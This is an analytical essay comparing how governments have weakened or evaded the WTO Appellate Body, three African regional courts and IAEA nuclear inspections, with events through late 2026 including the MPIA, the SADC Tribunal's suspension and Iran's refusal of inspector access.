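The United States also objects that the Appellate Body treated its reports as binding precedent. The International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *A Defense of the Beleaguered WTO Appellate Body* (2019) replies that if panels could disregard earlier appeal rulings, the system would not provide the security and predictability that governments asked for when they drafted the rules. It adds that the Appellate Body never claimed to issue "authoritative interpretations", which only the members can adopt. The disagreement is therefore about how strongly earlier reports bind panels, and the "cogent reasons" test of 2008 left panels little room to depart from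 them.

Of the American complaints, the one about deadlines has the strongest basis in the text of the rules. An appeal may in no case take longer than 90 days, but the Appellate Body often took longer, and from 2011 it did so without asking the parties to agree. Its defenders blame limited resources and the practical difficulties of the work. Empty seats made the delays worse after 2017 but cannot explain the earlier ones.

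American officials also objected to Appellate Body members finishing their cases after their terms had expired, arguing that only governments could decide who sits on the Appellate Body. *Shaffer, Elsig and Pollack on the Appellate Body Reappointment Crisis* (2017) replies that the body's working procedures had provided for this since 1996. The practice also avoids restarting an appeal with a new judge.

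In late 2019 the other members tried to meet these objections. A draft decision by New Zealand's ambassador, David Walker, would have confirmed the 90-day limit, stopped judges from taking new appeals near the end of their terms, and stated that WTO rulings do not create precedent. The United States rejected it, arguing that new wording would achieve little until WTO members understood why the judges had ignored the old wording. The argument is coherent, but no draft could meet that objection. The American block on appointments also protects American measures from any binding ruling.

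### An appeal court for the willing

In March 2020 the EU and other members announced the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA), which took effect at the end of April. It uses an existing clause in the WTO's dispute rules that lets disputing governments agree to arbitration. Participants promise not to block rulings in disputes with one another by appealing to the Appellate Body, which can no longer hear cases. If one of them wants to appeal, three arbitrators from a standing pool of ten hear the case and aim to finish within 90 days. Their award binds the parties without a vote of the members. The arbitrators can address only the issues needed to resolve the dispute, which answers part of the American criticism.

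The arrangement began with 19 participants, counting the EU as one. The United States, Britain, Japan and India were not among them (Zhou, *China, EU join 19-member temporary global trade dispute system*), but Japan joined in 2023 and Britain in 2025. *The UK Joins the MPIA* (2025), on the International Economic Law and Policy Blog, reports that the British government saw no immediate prospect of ending the impasse.

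By March 2026 the WTO counted 61 participants in the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA), including the EU and each of its 27 member states separately. Global Affairs Canada's *Joint statement by WTO Members participating in the MPIA* (2026) lists 34 names. The United States, India, Indonesia, South Korea, Türkiye and South Africa do not participate, and Benin is the only African participant.

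Alchempro's *EU welcomes Vietnam to WTO's alternative arbitration arrangement* reported in 2025 that participants in the arrangement accounted for 59.5 per cent of world trade, but it applies only when both sides of a dispute belong to it. If participants traded with everyone in proportion to size, only about 35 per cent of world trade would be between two participants. The largest gap in coverage is trade with the United States.

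Arbitrators have issued two awards under the arrangement, both in cases that the EU brought. In December 2022 they largely upheld a panel's ruling against Colombian duties on frozen chips from Europe. The EU complained in 2024 that Colombia had not fully complied. In July 2025 arbitrators partly reversed a panel that had favoured China, and ruled against Chinese court orders that barred owners of telecommunications patents from suing in other countries. Aceris Law presents such arbitration as a new way around the inoperative Appellate Body.

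WTO director-general Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala argues that the number of appeals is the wrong measure, because the arrangement succeeds when participants settle or accept a panel's ruling. That is reasonable, but two awards in six years are little evidence of how participants would respond to a very costly defeat. In *The MPIA and the Future of WTO Dispute Settlement*, Sumana and Van den Bossche (2025) regard the arrangement as a stopgap that might eventually cover all WTO members. Van den Bossche is a former Appellate Body judge whose seat remains empty.

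In 2021 the EU also gave itself the power to retaliate against a government that loses before a panel, refuses arbitration and appeals to the Appellate Body, which can no longer hear cases. This makes such appeals riskier for small economies, but a country as powerful as the United States can retaliate in turn.

### Yaoundé and the American position in 2026

In June 2022 WTO members set a 2024 deadline for restoring a fully working dispute system, but they missed it. Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026) finds no reported movement on the subject between December 2024 and its September 2026 update, although separate talks on dispute settlement had resumed by then.

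Trade ministers met in Yaoundé, Cameroon, from 26 to 30 March 2026. The conference ended without an overall declaration or agreement on its core priorities, according to the World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026). Down To Earth's *WTO MC14* reports that a draft declaration on reform put off substantive recommendations until the next ministerial conference. The chair's summary called dispute settlement a priority but left the work for "when conditions are ripe and all are ready to engage", as quoted by Third World Network.

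Three weeks later the United States questioned whether reform was possible. It said members would need to consider that question before talks could be productive, and that repeatedly asking for new judges suggested "a lack of seriousness" about fixing the system. In October the WTO's General Council, which runs the organisation between ministerial conferences, also ended a meeting without decisions on reform, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*.

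Members also discussed that month whether to make panel reports final. This would stop governments from blocking reports by appealing to a body that cannot hear the case, and it would not require reviving the Appellate Body, but nobody could then correct a panel's legal errors. In *New WTO Dispute Settlement Procedure* (1999), a review of the system's first three years, Hudec had instead asked whether the system still needed panels as a first stage.

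On 24 November 2026 Colombia, speaking for 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time that the WTO start filling the Appellate Body's vacancies. The United States refused, pointing to 56 examples of overreach between 2000 and 2019 that it had identified in October, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). At the same meeting it objected to a panel on its new tariffs against Brazil. The rules let a defendant delay a panel only once, so Brazil can obtain one by asking again. If Brazil wins, the United States can still appeal to the Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case.

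## Three African regional courts: similar attacks, different outcomes

Zimbabwe stopped a court in southern Africa from taking new cases by refusing to agree to the appointment of judges, the same method that left the WTO's Appellate Body without a quorum nine years later. Kenya and the Gambia also tried to weaken regional courts after losing cases in them, but had less success. All three campaigns were backlash, meaning that they aimed to curb or abolish the court and not only to resist one ruling.

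*Backlash against International Courts in West, East and Southern Africa* (Alter, Gathii and Helfer, 2016) compares the campaigns against the three courts, using case law, press releases, news reports and field research from 2011 to 2014 that included more than 50 interviews. Each court was young, belonged to a regional economic community and let individuals sue governments directly. Member governments could change a court's powers only by consensus, and a state could escape its jurisdiction only by leaving the community. Much of what the study reports about closed meetings comes from unnamed insiders, and many of its interviewees were judges or human rights lawyers with reasons to favour the courts.

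### Southern Africa: a court without judges

The Tribunal of the 16-member Southern African Development Community (SADC) began work in Windhoek, Namibia, in 2005. European donors had doubted that SADC could integrate the region without a credible way to settle disputes, so its governments modelled the Tribunal on the EU's Court of Justice. An article published by the British International Studies Association describes a wider pattern in which African governments endorsed international institutions after the Cold War to pre-empt pressure from donors. Some of these shallow commitments later had effects the governments had not expected.

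In 2006 the Zimbabwean government told Mike Campbell, a white farmer, that it would seize his land under President Robert Mugabe's redistribution programme. Campbell went to the Tribunal in October 2007, and 77 other farmers joined his case. Mugabe's supporters kidnapped and beat Campbell and burned his farm. On 28 November 2008 the Tribunal held that Zimbabwe had denied the farmers access to the courts, discriminated against them by race and failed to pay fair compensation.

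The judges had two ways to avoid a confrontation. They could reasonably have accepted Zimbabwe's argument that they could not apply the SADC treaty's general references to human rights until members adopted a separate protocol. They could also have ruled only on access to the courts, which Alter and colleagues think would have given the farmers a mostly symbolic victory. Instead they condemned the way the government had carried out its land programme. One judge disagreed that the programme was discriminatory, because white farmers owned most of the farmland and any redistribution would affect them most.

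Mugabe called the farmers' case "absolute nonsense". In June 2009 the Tribunal found Zimbabwe in contempt and reported it to the Summit, the meeting of SADC's heads of state, which could impose sanctions but had never done so. Zimbabwe's justice minister replied that the Tribunal did not legally exist because too few states had ratified its protocol.

The Summit controlled both the Tribunal's powers and the appointment of its judges, and Mugabe could block decisions on either. In August 2010 the heads of state ordered a six-month review of the Tribunal and did not renew the terms of five judges. That left four, too few to accept new cases. The legal scholar who carried out the review rejected Zimbabwe's arguments, and the region's justice ministers recommended reappointing the judges. In May 2011 the Summit instead announced a moratorium on all cases. In August 2012 it called for a new protocol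 limiting the Tribunal to disputes between states, and it adopted that protocol two years later.

Throughout, the Tribunal's judges defended it in speeches, while campaign groups and the SADC Lawyers Association lobbied ministers. SADC's executive secretary at first publicly denied Zimbabwe's claim that the Summit had suspended the Tribunal. But the secretariat later shut the Tribunal's supporters out of meetings, and several insiders told the researchers that secretariat staff had helped Zimbabwe misstate the Summit's decisions. The Lawyers Association depended on volunteers because national bar associations often paid their dues late. Better-funded groups relied on foreign donors, which made it easy for Mugabe to call them fronts for the West.

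The Tribunal had heard only about 20 cases, none of them brought by a state, so a court limited to disputes between states would probably have no cases. Two-thirds of the members must ratify the new protocol before it takes effect. As tralac, a South African trade law centre, points out, the heads of state never formally abolished the existing Tribunal.

The SADC Lawyers Association called on its members to challenge the suspension of the SADC Tribunal in their national courts, according to Legalbrief, and the Law Society of South Africa did so. In 2018 the High Court in Pretoria held that President Jacob Zuma had violated the constitution by helping to suspend the Tribunal and by signing its new protocol. The Constitutional Court agreed that December and ordered the president to withdraw the signature. In Tanzania, the High Court considered a similar challenge premature because the country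 had not ratified the protocol.

The South African judgment bound only South Africa's government and could not reinstate the Tribunal's judges, but the Institute for Security Studies' *Will South Africa fight for the SADC Tribunal's revival?* credits it with inspiring a regional campaign. *SADC makes tentative move to revive suspended Tribunal* (Fabricius, 2025) reports that in July 2025 SADC's justice ministers asked for a meeting of legal experts by the end of October. Nicole Fritz, a lawyer who had campaigned for the Tribunal in 2011, told Fabricius she doubted that leaders would again let an outside court supervise domestic matters.

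The Tribunal was on the ministers' agenda again in June 2026. CITE's *Regional farmers' group calls for revival of SADC Tribunal* (2026) reports that a farmers' organisation urged them simply to appoint judges, and threatened to sue if they gave no date. In August the leaders of four member states signed a treaty amendment that would let the Summit suspend members at least four years behind on their dues, according to SAnews' *SADC strengthens regional cooperation through new legal instruments* (2026). The amendment changes the article that the Summit never used against Zimbabwe. allAfrica's *SADC Administrative Tribunal Honours Outgoing Justices and Swears in New Members* (2026) reports that six new judges took office on 30 November at SADC's separate tribunal for staff disputes, so SADC governments can still agree on judges for a court that does not threaten them.

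### East Africa: a new treaty in seventeen days

In 2006 the East African Community had three members: Kenya, Uganda and Tanzania. Its treaty requires each national parliament to elect members of a regional assembly, but Kenya's government divided the country's seats among the parties instead. Opposition politicians sued. On 27 November 2006 the East African Court of Justice, in Arusha, ordered the Community not to recognise Kenya's nominees until the court had decided the case.

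Kenya first proposed abolishing the Court. Tanzanian officials thought this too extreme, and Uganda's president, who hoped to lead an East African federation, did not want the Community to collapse. Kenya then accused the Court's two Kenyan judges of corruption and demanded that they leave the case. Kenya had to apologise to one of them because it had earlier praised his service in Kenya and wished him well at the regional court.

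Kenya's third attempt was to change the treaty, which required the agreement of all three governments. Its attorney general drafted the amendments himself and chaired the meeting that finalised them on 7 December. Ministers approved them the next day. The three governments adopted them separately between 11 and 13 December, and their presidents gave final approval on 14 December, 17 days after the ruling.

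The amendments created an appeals division, gave private litigants only two months to file a complaint, and added grounds for removing judges. They also barred the Court from reviewing matters that the treaty leaves to national institutions. Community rules required consultation with civil society, but Alter and colleagues found no evidence that the secretariat had told outside groups about the plan. The East African Law Society protested and later sued. In 2008 the Court agreed that the governments had broken the rules by excluding the public, but left the amendments in force.

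Kenya still lost the original dispute. Uganda and Tanzania refused to help it evade the ruling, and in May 2007 Kenya's parliament adopted new rules and held a proper election. The Court also began hearing human rights complaints by treating them as breaches of the treaty's general principles, even though members had never adopted the protocol that was supposed to give it that jurisdiction.

The two-month limit has had a more lasting effect than the threat to the judges. The appeals division applies it strictly, which has let governments defeat several credible human rights complaints. In 2023 the Court's lower division dismissed a challenge to an oil pipeline from Uganda to the Tanzanian coast because the campaigners had filed too late, and their appeal failed in 2025. The Community has grown to eight members since the amendments were adopted, so a government would probably find it harder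 to rush through another set.

### West Africa: a proposal that failed

The Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) gave its court the power to hear human rights cases in 2005. Individuals can sue there without first trying their national courts, a step most international human rights bodies require. In June 2008 the court held the Gambia responsible for torturing Ebrima Manneh, a journalist, and ordered the government to release him and pay $100,000. The Gambia had refused to take part in the case. In June 2009 the court rejected the government's objections to hearing a 2007 case about a second journalist, Musa Saidykhan, who had gone into exile.

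That September President Yahya Jammeh's government proposed six changes to the court's powers. Among other things, litigants would have to use national courts first and then file within 12 months, and the court could apply only treaties that the accused state had ratified. The Gambia had not ratified the UN Convention against Torture, and human rights groups said the government was trying to stop Saidykhan's case. The changes looked modest, however, and an ECOWAS meeting in 2013 recommended one of them, an appeals stage.

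Lawyers in the ECOWAS secretariat had already alerted these groups. Eleven organisations issued a joint statement, and two of them asked the court for an emergency order against the proposals. Two days later legal experts from the member states met and advised against the changes. The justice ministers endorsed that advice within about a week. Accounts differ on whether they did so unanimously or by nine votes to six, and on whether the Gambia withdrew its plan.

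The Gambia still had not complied with the Manneh judgment, or with a later award of $200,000 to Saidykhan, when Alter and colleagues published their study in 2016. The ECOWAS court had therefore kept its full status without gaining authority over the government that attacked it. Kenya, by contrast, had obeyed the East African Court's ruling, although that court had lost some of its powers. Jammeh lost an election in December 2016 and left the country in January 2017 after ECOWAS states sent troops.

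### Leaving, and withdrawing access

A government that cannot persuade its neighbours to weaken a court can still leave the community. In January 2024 the military governments of Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger announced that they were leaving ECOWAS, and their departure took effect a year later. Their main grievances were the sanctions ECOWAS had imposed after their coups and its threat to use force in Niger. The court played a smaller part, though in December 2023 it had ordered Niger to free its deposed president, Mohamed Bazoum, and restore him to office. Niger did not comply. When the three countries left, more than 70 million people lost access to the court for future violations by their governments.

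Governments can escape individual complaints much more easily at the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights. Individuals and most campaign groups can sue a state there only if it has made a separate declaration allowing it, and the government can withdraw that declaration without anyone's approval. The Court ruled in 2016 that a withdrawal takes effect after a year and does not end pending cases.

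Twelve states had made the declaration by early 2025, and five of them have withdrawn it: Rwanda in 2016, Tanzania in 2019, Benin and Côte d'Ivoire in 2020, and Tunisia in 2025. Rwanda withdrew days before a hearing in a case brought by Victoire Ingabire, a jailed opposition leader. Côte d'Ivoire withdrew a week after the Court told it to suspend an arrest warrant against Guillaume Soro, a presidential candidate. Tanzania, which hosts the Court, had been the defendant in more cases than any other state.

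A withdrawal does less damage to the court as a whole than Zimbabwe's campaign did, because people in other countries can still sue, and the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights can still bring cases against the state that withdrew. The three Sahel states had all made the declaration, so when those states left ECOWAS, their citizens still had a regional court to turn to.

### The ruling or the procedure?

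Alter and colleagues argue that the outcomes depended on whether secretariats followed the consultation rules and on how well lawyers and campaigners could mobilise. They reject the idea that the most provocative ruling simply drew the most damaging response.

| | SADC Tribunal | East African Court of Justice | ECOWAS court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government attacking it | Zimbabwe | Kenya | The Gambia |
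| Governments that had to agree | 15 | 3 | 15 |
| Time from ruling to collective decision | About 45 months | 17 days | About 16 months |
| Main defenders | Judges, justice ministers, lawyers, campaigners; the secretariat at first | Uganda and Tanzania (against abolition); the regional Law Society | Secretariat lawyers, human rights groups, the regional bar association |
| Change to the court | Individuals lost access | Appeals division, short deadline, new grounds for removing judges | None |
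| Did the government obey the ruling? | No, apart from about $20,000 enforced through South African courts | Yes | No |

How much each ruling provoked governments explains the outcomes better than they allow. No government would openly defend torturing journalists, so the Gambia got little sympathy. Kenya had an arguable legal point about its own elections. Zimbabwe could present its case as a defence of land reform against white farmers, and other leaders feared similar rulings at home. The court that ruled against the Gambia lost nothing, while the one that ruled against Zimbabwe lost the most. The Gambia was also the weakest of the three governments that attacked the courts, but the West African court had ruled against several other governments in the region, which gave them their own reasons to want it weakened.

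The strongest evidence for the role of procedure comes from the SADC case, where the same governments considered the same ruling in two settings. Their justice ministers repeatedly backed plans that kept access for individuals, while the heads of state, meeting in private, eventually sided with Zimbabwe. The African Court's record supports the same conclusion. Where a government could act alone, it succeeded every time, in disputes as different as an arrest warrant and a jailed politician's appeal.

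The evidence about civil society and secretariats is weaker. Lawyers and campaigners mobilised in all three regions, and the East African Law Society had a secure income from compulsory fees, yet Kenya got its amendments before the society could intervene. Access to the decision-making seems to have mattered more than the strength of the groups. Secretariats can provide that access, but their willingness to help may depend on the balance of power. SADC's staff became less helpful as Mugabe gained the advantage, and Alter and colleagues accept that this may have reflected political reality.

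They also argue that delay helps a court's supporters, because tempers can cool while campaigners organise. But the SADC dispute lasted far longer than the others, and the delay helped Zimbabwe, since the Tribunal was running out of judges. The ECOWAS court's protocol keeps judges in office until their successors arrive, so its judges went on hearing cases when appointments were delayed for several years. The SADC protocol had no rule for what happens when a judge's term expires and nobody fills the seat. The 2011 review recommended reappointing judges automatically unless the Summit chose to replace them, but Mugabe could block that change too.

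## The International Atomic Energy Agency: inspection powers widened after failure

A government can stop an inspectorate by keeping the inspectors out, without the support from other heads of state that Zimbabwe needed to close a regional court. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna has faced this limit since 1957. It promotes civil uses of nuclear energy and applies safeguards, which use accounting, monitoring and inspection to check that governments do not divert nuclear material to weapons. A secretariat under a director general carries out the inspections and reports to a Board of Governors made up of 35 member governments.

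### Five legal steps

The leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada first publicly proposed nuclear safeguards in November 1945, as a condition for exchanging atomic knowledge (Fischer, *Nuclear Safeguards*, 2007). The IAEA's founders kept the principle of giving help in return for inspection. The Agency's Statute gives inspectors access "at all times to all places and data" they need. But Rockwood (2013), a former Agency lawyer, explains in *Legal Framework for IAEA Safeguards* that a country does not accept inspections merely by joining. It has to consent to them, usually in a separate agreement that determines what inspectors may see.

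| Step | What inspectors could see | Who had to agree | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute, 1957 | Nothing until a state signed an agreement | Each state | President Eisenhower's 1953 plan to share civil nuclear technology |
| First rules, 1961 | Small reactors; large ones from 1964 | The Board, then each state that came under the rules | The first nuclear exports, and an American wish to hand its own checks on them to the Agency |
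| Wider system, 1965 | Listed reactors and materials; reprocessing plants from 1966 and fuel factories from 1968 | The Board, after a unanimous vote of all members, then each state concerned | Growing nuclear trade |
| Full-scope agreements, 1972 | All nuclear material in a country's peaceful activities, with routine visits limited to agreed points | The Board, then each state, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges to sign | The treaty, in force from 1970 |
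| Additional Protocol, 1997 | Mines, waste, research and every building on a nuclear site, plus samples from elsewhere | The Board, then each state, voluntarily | Iraq and North Korea |

Until 1972, safeguards applied to specific goods. If a country imported a reactor under an agreement of the 1965 type, inspectors checked that reactor, its fuel and any material made with it. They had no right to inspect a second reactor that the country had built by itself.

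India's test of a nuclear explosive on 18 May 1974 showed how much IAEA safeguards left out. Two IAEA inspectors were in the country that day, and one of them learned of the test from the newspapers, according to Reyes (2024), in *Inspectors for Peace by Elisabeth Roehrlich*. The plutonium came from a reactor that Canada had supplied without IAEA safeguards, so the inspectors had not overlooked anything they were entitled to see. India called the explosion peaceful. Later that year the Board accepted that a promise not to use safeguarded items for military purposes ruled out every kind of nuclear explosive, because nobody could tell a peaceful device from a weapon.

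The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) allows only five countries to have nuclear weapons and requires all its other members to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. The full-scope agreements of 1972 put this requirement into practice, but they also narrowed access by limiting routine inspections to "strategic points" that the Agency and the government had agreed for each facility. If the government's information was not enough, inspectors could go further in a special inspection.

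### How an inspection becomes a finding

Under a full-scope agreement, the government first declares all its nuclear material and the design of every nuclear facility, including those still under construction. It must also run a national accounting system, a duty that Fischer's *History of the IAEA* traces to the committee that drafted the standard agreement in 1970. Inspectors then compare the declarations with plant records and what they count, weigh and measure themselves.

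For each facility and period, they calculate the material unaccounted for:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg, ships 45 kg and has 104.4 kg left. According to its records it should have 105 kg, so 0.6 kg is missing. If the combined measurements have a standard error of 0.4 kg, a gap of 0.6 kg could easily be chance. A gap of 2 kg would be too large to attribute to chance, so the inspectors would demand an explanation.

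The method works less well in large plants. The Agency treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly the amount from which a country could make a bomb. In a plant that processes 8,000 kg a year, a measurement error of 1 per cent comes to 80 kg, ten times that amount. Inspectors therefore also use seals and cameras, which show whether anyone has moved material between visits. Since the 1990s they have also taken environmental samples by wiping surfaces with cloth and analysing the particles. The particles can reveal how highly someone enriched uranium there. They can also show when someone separated plutonium from spent fuel, because one form of plutonium decays into americium at a known rate.

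Such evidence rarely proves a violation by itself. Rockwood writes that it usually raises doubts, which the Agency tries to resolve by asking for explanations, documents or access to more places. If that fails, the director general reports to the Board, which can order the government to take any step the Board considers "essential and urgent". The Board can also conclude that the Agency cannot verify that no material has gone missing, and report the country to the UN Security Council. It can do this without proof of a bomb, and the rules do not formally define non-compliance.

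The Board decides such matters by majority vote, so one government cannot block a finding as the United States blocks appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body. But any of the five permanent members of the Security Council can then veto sanctions. Rockwood lists five countries that the Board had reported: Iraq, North Korea and Iran, plus Romania and Libya for information only. The Board also reported Syria in 2011.

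### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq had joined the NPT and had a full-scope agreement. Through the 1980s inspectors regularly visited Tuwaitha, its main nuclear research centre near Baghdad, and found the declared material in place. Meanwhile Iraq was trying to enrich uranium for weapons in undeclared buildings, some of them at Tuwaitha. Inspectors discovered the extent of the programme only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, when the Security Council gave them far wider rights.

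The Agency's earlier reports on Iraq described the declared material accurately but gave a false picture of the country. The IAEA later acknowledged that its system had until then focused mainly on what governments declared.

Lawyers still disagree about whether the fault lay in the rules or in how the Agency used them. *INFCIRC 153 after 25 years*, named after the document number of the standard agreement, argues that the drafters always meant the agreement to cover undeclared material and that people had misread it. On that view, the Agency already had the power to look for hidden sites but failed to use it. *Additional Protocol Negotiating History* (2014), a post on the blog Arms Control Law, disputes Rockwood's reading of the Agency's powers. It cites a study of the 1990s negotiations, in which the need for new legal authority was a fundamental question.

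In February 1992 the Board settled the matter for practical purposes by affirming that the Agency has both the right and the duty to verify that a government's declaration is complete as well as correct. States did not have to ratify this interpretation. The ILO's Committee of Experts had also widened a treaty by interpretation, but employers could object that the experts had no mandate to do so. That objection is harder to make against the Board, because governments themselves adopt its interpretations.

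### The wider powers of the 1990s

In the same month the Board required governments to submit the design of a new facility as soon as they decided to build it, instead of shortly before nuclear material arrived. In 1993 it asked the secretariat for a fuller set of reforms. The secretariat separated the measures it could take under existing agreements, such as environmental sampling during inspections, from those that needed new consent. The Board let the first group go ahead in June 1995. A committee open to governments negotiated the second group, and the Board approved the result, the Model Additional Protocol, on 15 May 1997.

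The protocol allows the Agency to draw a broader conclusion about a country. For a state with only a full-scope agreement, the Agency's annual conclusion covers just declared material. If the state has also accepted the protocol, and inspectors find no sign of undeclared material or activities, the Agency can conclude that all nuclear material in the country remained in peaceful use.

More than 130 states have brought the Additional Protocol into force. This is strong evidence of the agency's authority, because they chose to open more sites to inspection. But states can also decline the protocol, including those that raise the most concern. Brazil and Egypt have long refused it, although nobody has accused them of building a bomb. The argument that the failure in Iraq justified wider powers therefore worked best with governments that had little to hide.

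Mayhew (2023) finds that much of the development of safeguards has been a reaction to outside events. One exception came in 2005, when the Board tightened the rules for countries with very little nuclear material. An earlier protocol had exempted them from most reporting and inspection, and the secretariat persuaded the Board that this was a weakness before any scandal exposed it.

### The UN Special Commission in Iraq

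The inspectors who uncovered Iraq's programme had powers that no ordinary safeguards agreement provides. In April 1991 the Security Council made disarmament a condition of the ceasefire. It created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to deal with chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, and put the IAEA, assisted by UNSCOM, in charge of the nuclear work. Inspectors could enter any site without notice, seize documents and fly surveillance aircraft. Trade sanctions would stay in place until Iraq had disarmed, and the United States threatened to use force.

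This backing worked at first. In June 1991 Iraqi soldiers fired over the heads of inspectors photographing trucks loaded with enrichment equipment. In September Iraq held 44 inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days for refusing to give up documents on the weapons programme. Iraq backed down both times under pressure from the Council.

UNSCOM gained access without years of accepted decisions behind it, but that access depended on the Security Council staying united. By 1997 Russia, France and China wanted to ease the sanctions, while American officials suggested that they would keep them for as long as Saddam Hussein ruled. Iraq therefore had less to gain by cooperating and less to fear from refusing. It ended cooperation in October 1998. UNSCOM's inspectors left in December, hours before American and British air strikes, and never returned. Weeks later, newspapers reported that American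 intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on the Iraqi leadership.

The eavesdropping damaged UNSCOM's claim to be impartial, but the commission's disarmament work had been more effective than many governments believed. After invading Iraq in 2003, the United States searched for the weapons and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its stocks in the 1990s. The IAEA had returned to Iraq in late 2002 and reported in March 2003 that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The American government dismissed this finding, but it proved correct.

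### North Korea and South Africa

North Korea's full-scope agreement took effect in April 1992. The government declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium once, in 1990. But samples from its Yongbyon complex indicated that it had separated plutonium several times over a longer period, so it probably had more than it admitted. The Agency asked to visit two undeclared sites that appeared to hold waste from the separation, but North Korea said they were military installations unrelated to nuclear work.

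In February 1993 the director general, Hans Blix, demanded a special inspection. The Board saw American satellite photographs of the sites and gave North Korea a month to comply. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT, and on 1 April the Board reported the country to the Security Council. The Council called on North Korea to admit the inspectors but imposed no penalty. China, which could veto sanctions, abstained.

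A 1994 deal with the United States froze North Korea's plutonium programme under IAEA monitoring but put off the question of past production. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002, left the treaty the following month and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. With its new methods, the Agency had exposed a false declaration within months, which it had not done in Iraq with its old ones, but it still could not get into the two buildings.

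South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before it joined the NPT in July 1991, but disclosed them only in March 1993. The inspectors' task was harder than in North Korea because they had to judge whether a country that had already made bombs was hiding any material, and officials had destroyed many of the records. The inspectors reconstructed the enrichment plant's output from years of operating logs and compared it with the uranium in stock. The government let them interview former staff and visit any site they had reason to ask for. They watched workers fill in the shafts that South Africa had drilled for a nuclear test. The Agency found nothing to suggest that South Africa's declaration was incomplete.

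South Africa and North Korea had signed the same standard agreement, so the Agency's legal powers cannot explain the difference. South Africa was ending apartheid and its diplomatic isolation. It needed other governments to believe it had disarmed, and inspectors could help convince them. North Korea would have revealed its secret, and possibly lost its weapons programme, by opening the two sites.

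### How the Agency gained authority

The historian Elisabeth Roehrlich's *Inspectors for Peace* (2022) explains why most governments accepted inspections. Rentetzi, Buns and colleagues (2024) summarise and debate her argument in *Roundtable Review 15-24*. In its early years the Agency attracted members mainly by offering technical help with medicine, farming and power generation, and its safeguards were rudimentary. Developing countries called inspections a form of great-power imperialism, and industrial countries feared that inspectors would steal commercial secrets. The offer of technology kept both groups in the Agency, so it already had a broad membership when the NPT greatly expanded its inspection work.

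Roehrlich also argues that the Agency depended on appearing purely technical. Everyone knew that checking for bombs was political, but pretending otherwise allowed American and Soviet officials to work together. The pretense became harder to maintain from the 1970s. Members voted South Africa off the Board in 1977 over apartheid, and in 1982 they rejected Israel's credentials after its attack on an Iraqi reactor. The United States responded to the rejection by boycotting the Agency for a time.

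In the same roundtable, the historian Akira Kurosaki objects that Roehrlich does not show whether the Agency's leaders deliberately used technical aid to protect the Agency's position, or whether the Agency would have declined without the aid. He also notes that she judges the Agency's success by its survival and broad acceptance and does not try to measure how far it prevented the spread of nuclear weapons. Her account is therefore more useful for understanding why states stayed in the Agency than for judging whether they followed its rules.

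The political scientist Robert Brown, in *Controlling “the Absolute Weapon”* (2012), defines authority as the power to issue rules and commands that others expect they must follow. He argues that governments delegate decisions to the Agency because its expertise and distance from their disputes make its judgments more believable than their own. If it does the job well, they delegate more, and over time it gains power over the governments that created it. In *Nuclear Authority* (2015), Brown calls 1986 to 1998 a period of challenge and dates the Agency's authority from 1998.

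This fits the 1990s well. After Iraq, governments strengthened the agency instead of giving the search for hidden programmes to a new body. Its work in South Africa and North Korea suggested it could learn. Brown counts Iraq in 2002–03 and Libya's disarmament in 2004 as further gains, but concedes that North Korea remained a dilemma and that the handling of Iran raised questions. According to Landreth's review of *Nuclear Authority*, Brown also describes how technology shared under the technical bargain laid the foundation for the programmes in North Korea and Iran. The review notes that many researchers want a similar agency for AI.

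### Iran since June 2025

The Board first reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, over nuclear work that Iran had hidden for years. Under a 2015 deal with six powers, Iran limited its enrichment and applied the Additional Protocol in return for sanctions relief. The United States left the deal in 2018. Iran stopped applying the protocol in 2021, so inspectors had lost part of their access well before the events in the table.

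| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | The Board finds Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions; Iran declares a new enrichment plant at Isfahan |
| 13–24 June 2025 | Israel attacks Iran; the United States bombs Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan on 22 June |
| 2 July 2025 | Iran brings into force a law suspending cooperation with the Agency; inspectors leave two days later |
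| September 2025 | Iran and the Agency agree in Cairo to resume inspections, but the agreement stalls when Britain, France and Germany trigger the return of UN sanctions |
| 20 November 2025 | The Board demands full information and access, by 19 votes to 3 with 12 abstentions |
| 28 February 2026 | American and Israeli strikes kill Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and start a second war, in which nuclear sites come under attack again |
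| June 2026 | The Board adopts another resolution on Iran |
| September 2026 | The Board refers Iran to the Security Council; inspectors visit the Bushehr power plant |
| 13 November 2026 | The director general, Rafael Grossi, proposes a gradual return of inspectors |
| 15 November 2026 | Iran refuses access to the damaged sites until the war has ended for good |

Qazinform's *IAEA urges wider access in Iran as Tehran rejects new resolution* reports that after the November 2025 vote, Iran offered to cooperate only on facilities the attacks had not damaged. A year later, Iran had not softened its position on the bombed sites. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026) reports that the deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said Iran's conditions must also be met and suspected that the Agency wanted to find out how well American weapons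 had worked.

The most urgent question concerns 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, the Agency's estimate of Iran's stock on 13 June 2025. That amount contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. The Agency's rule of thumb is 25 kg of uranium-235 per weapon, so it says the stock could be enough for up to ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. Nobody outside Iran has verified where the stock is since the first strikes. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) explains that inspectors were due to visit the new plant at Isfahan on the day Israel attacked, so they have never seen it and still do not know its exact location.

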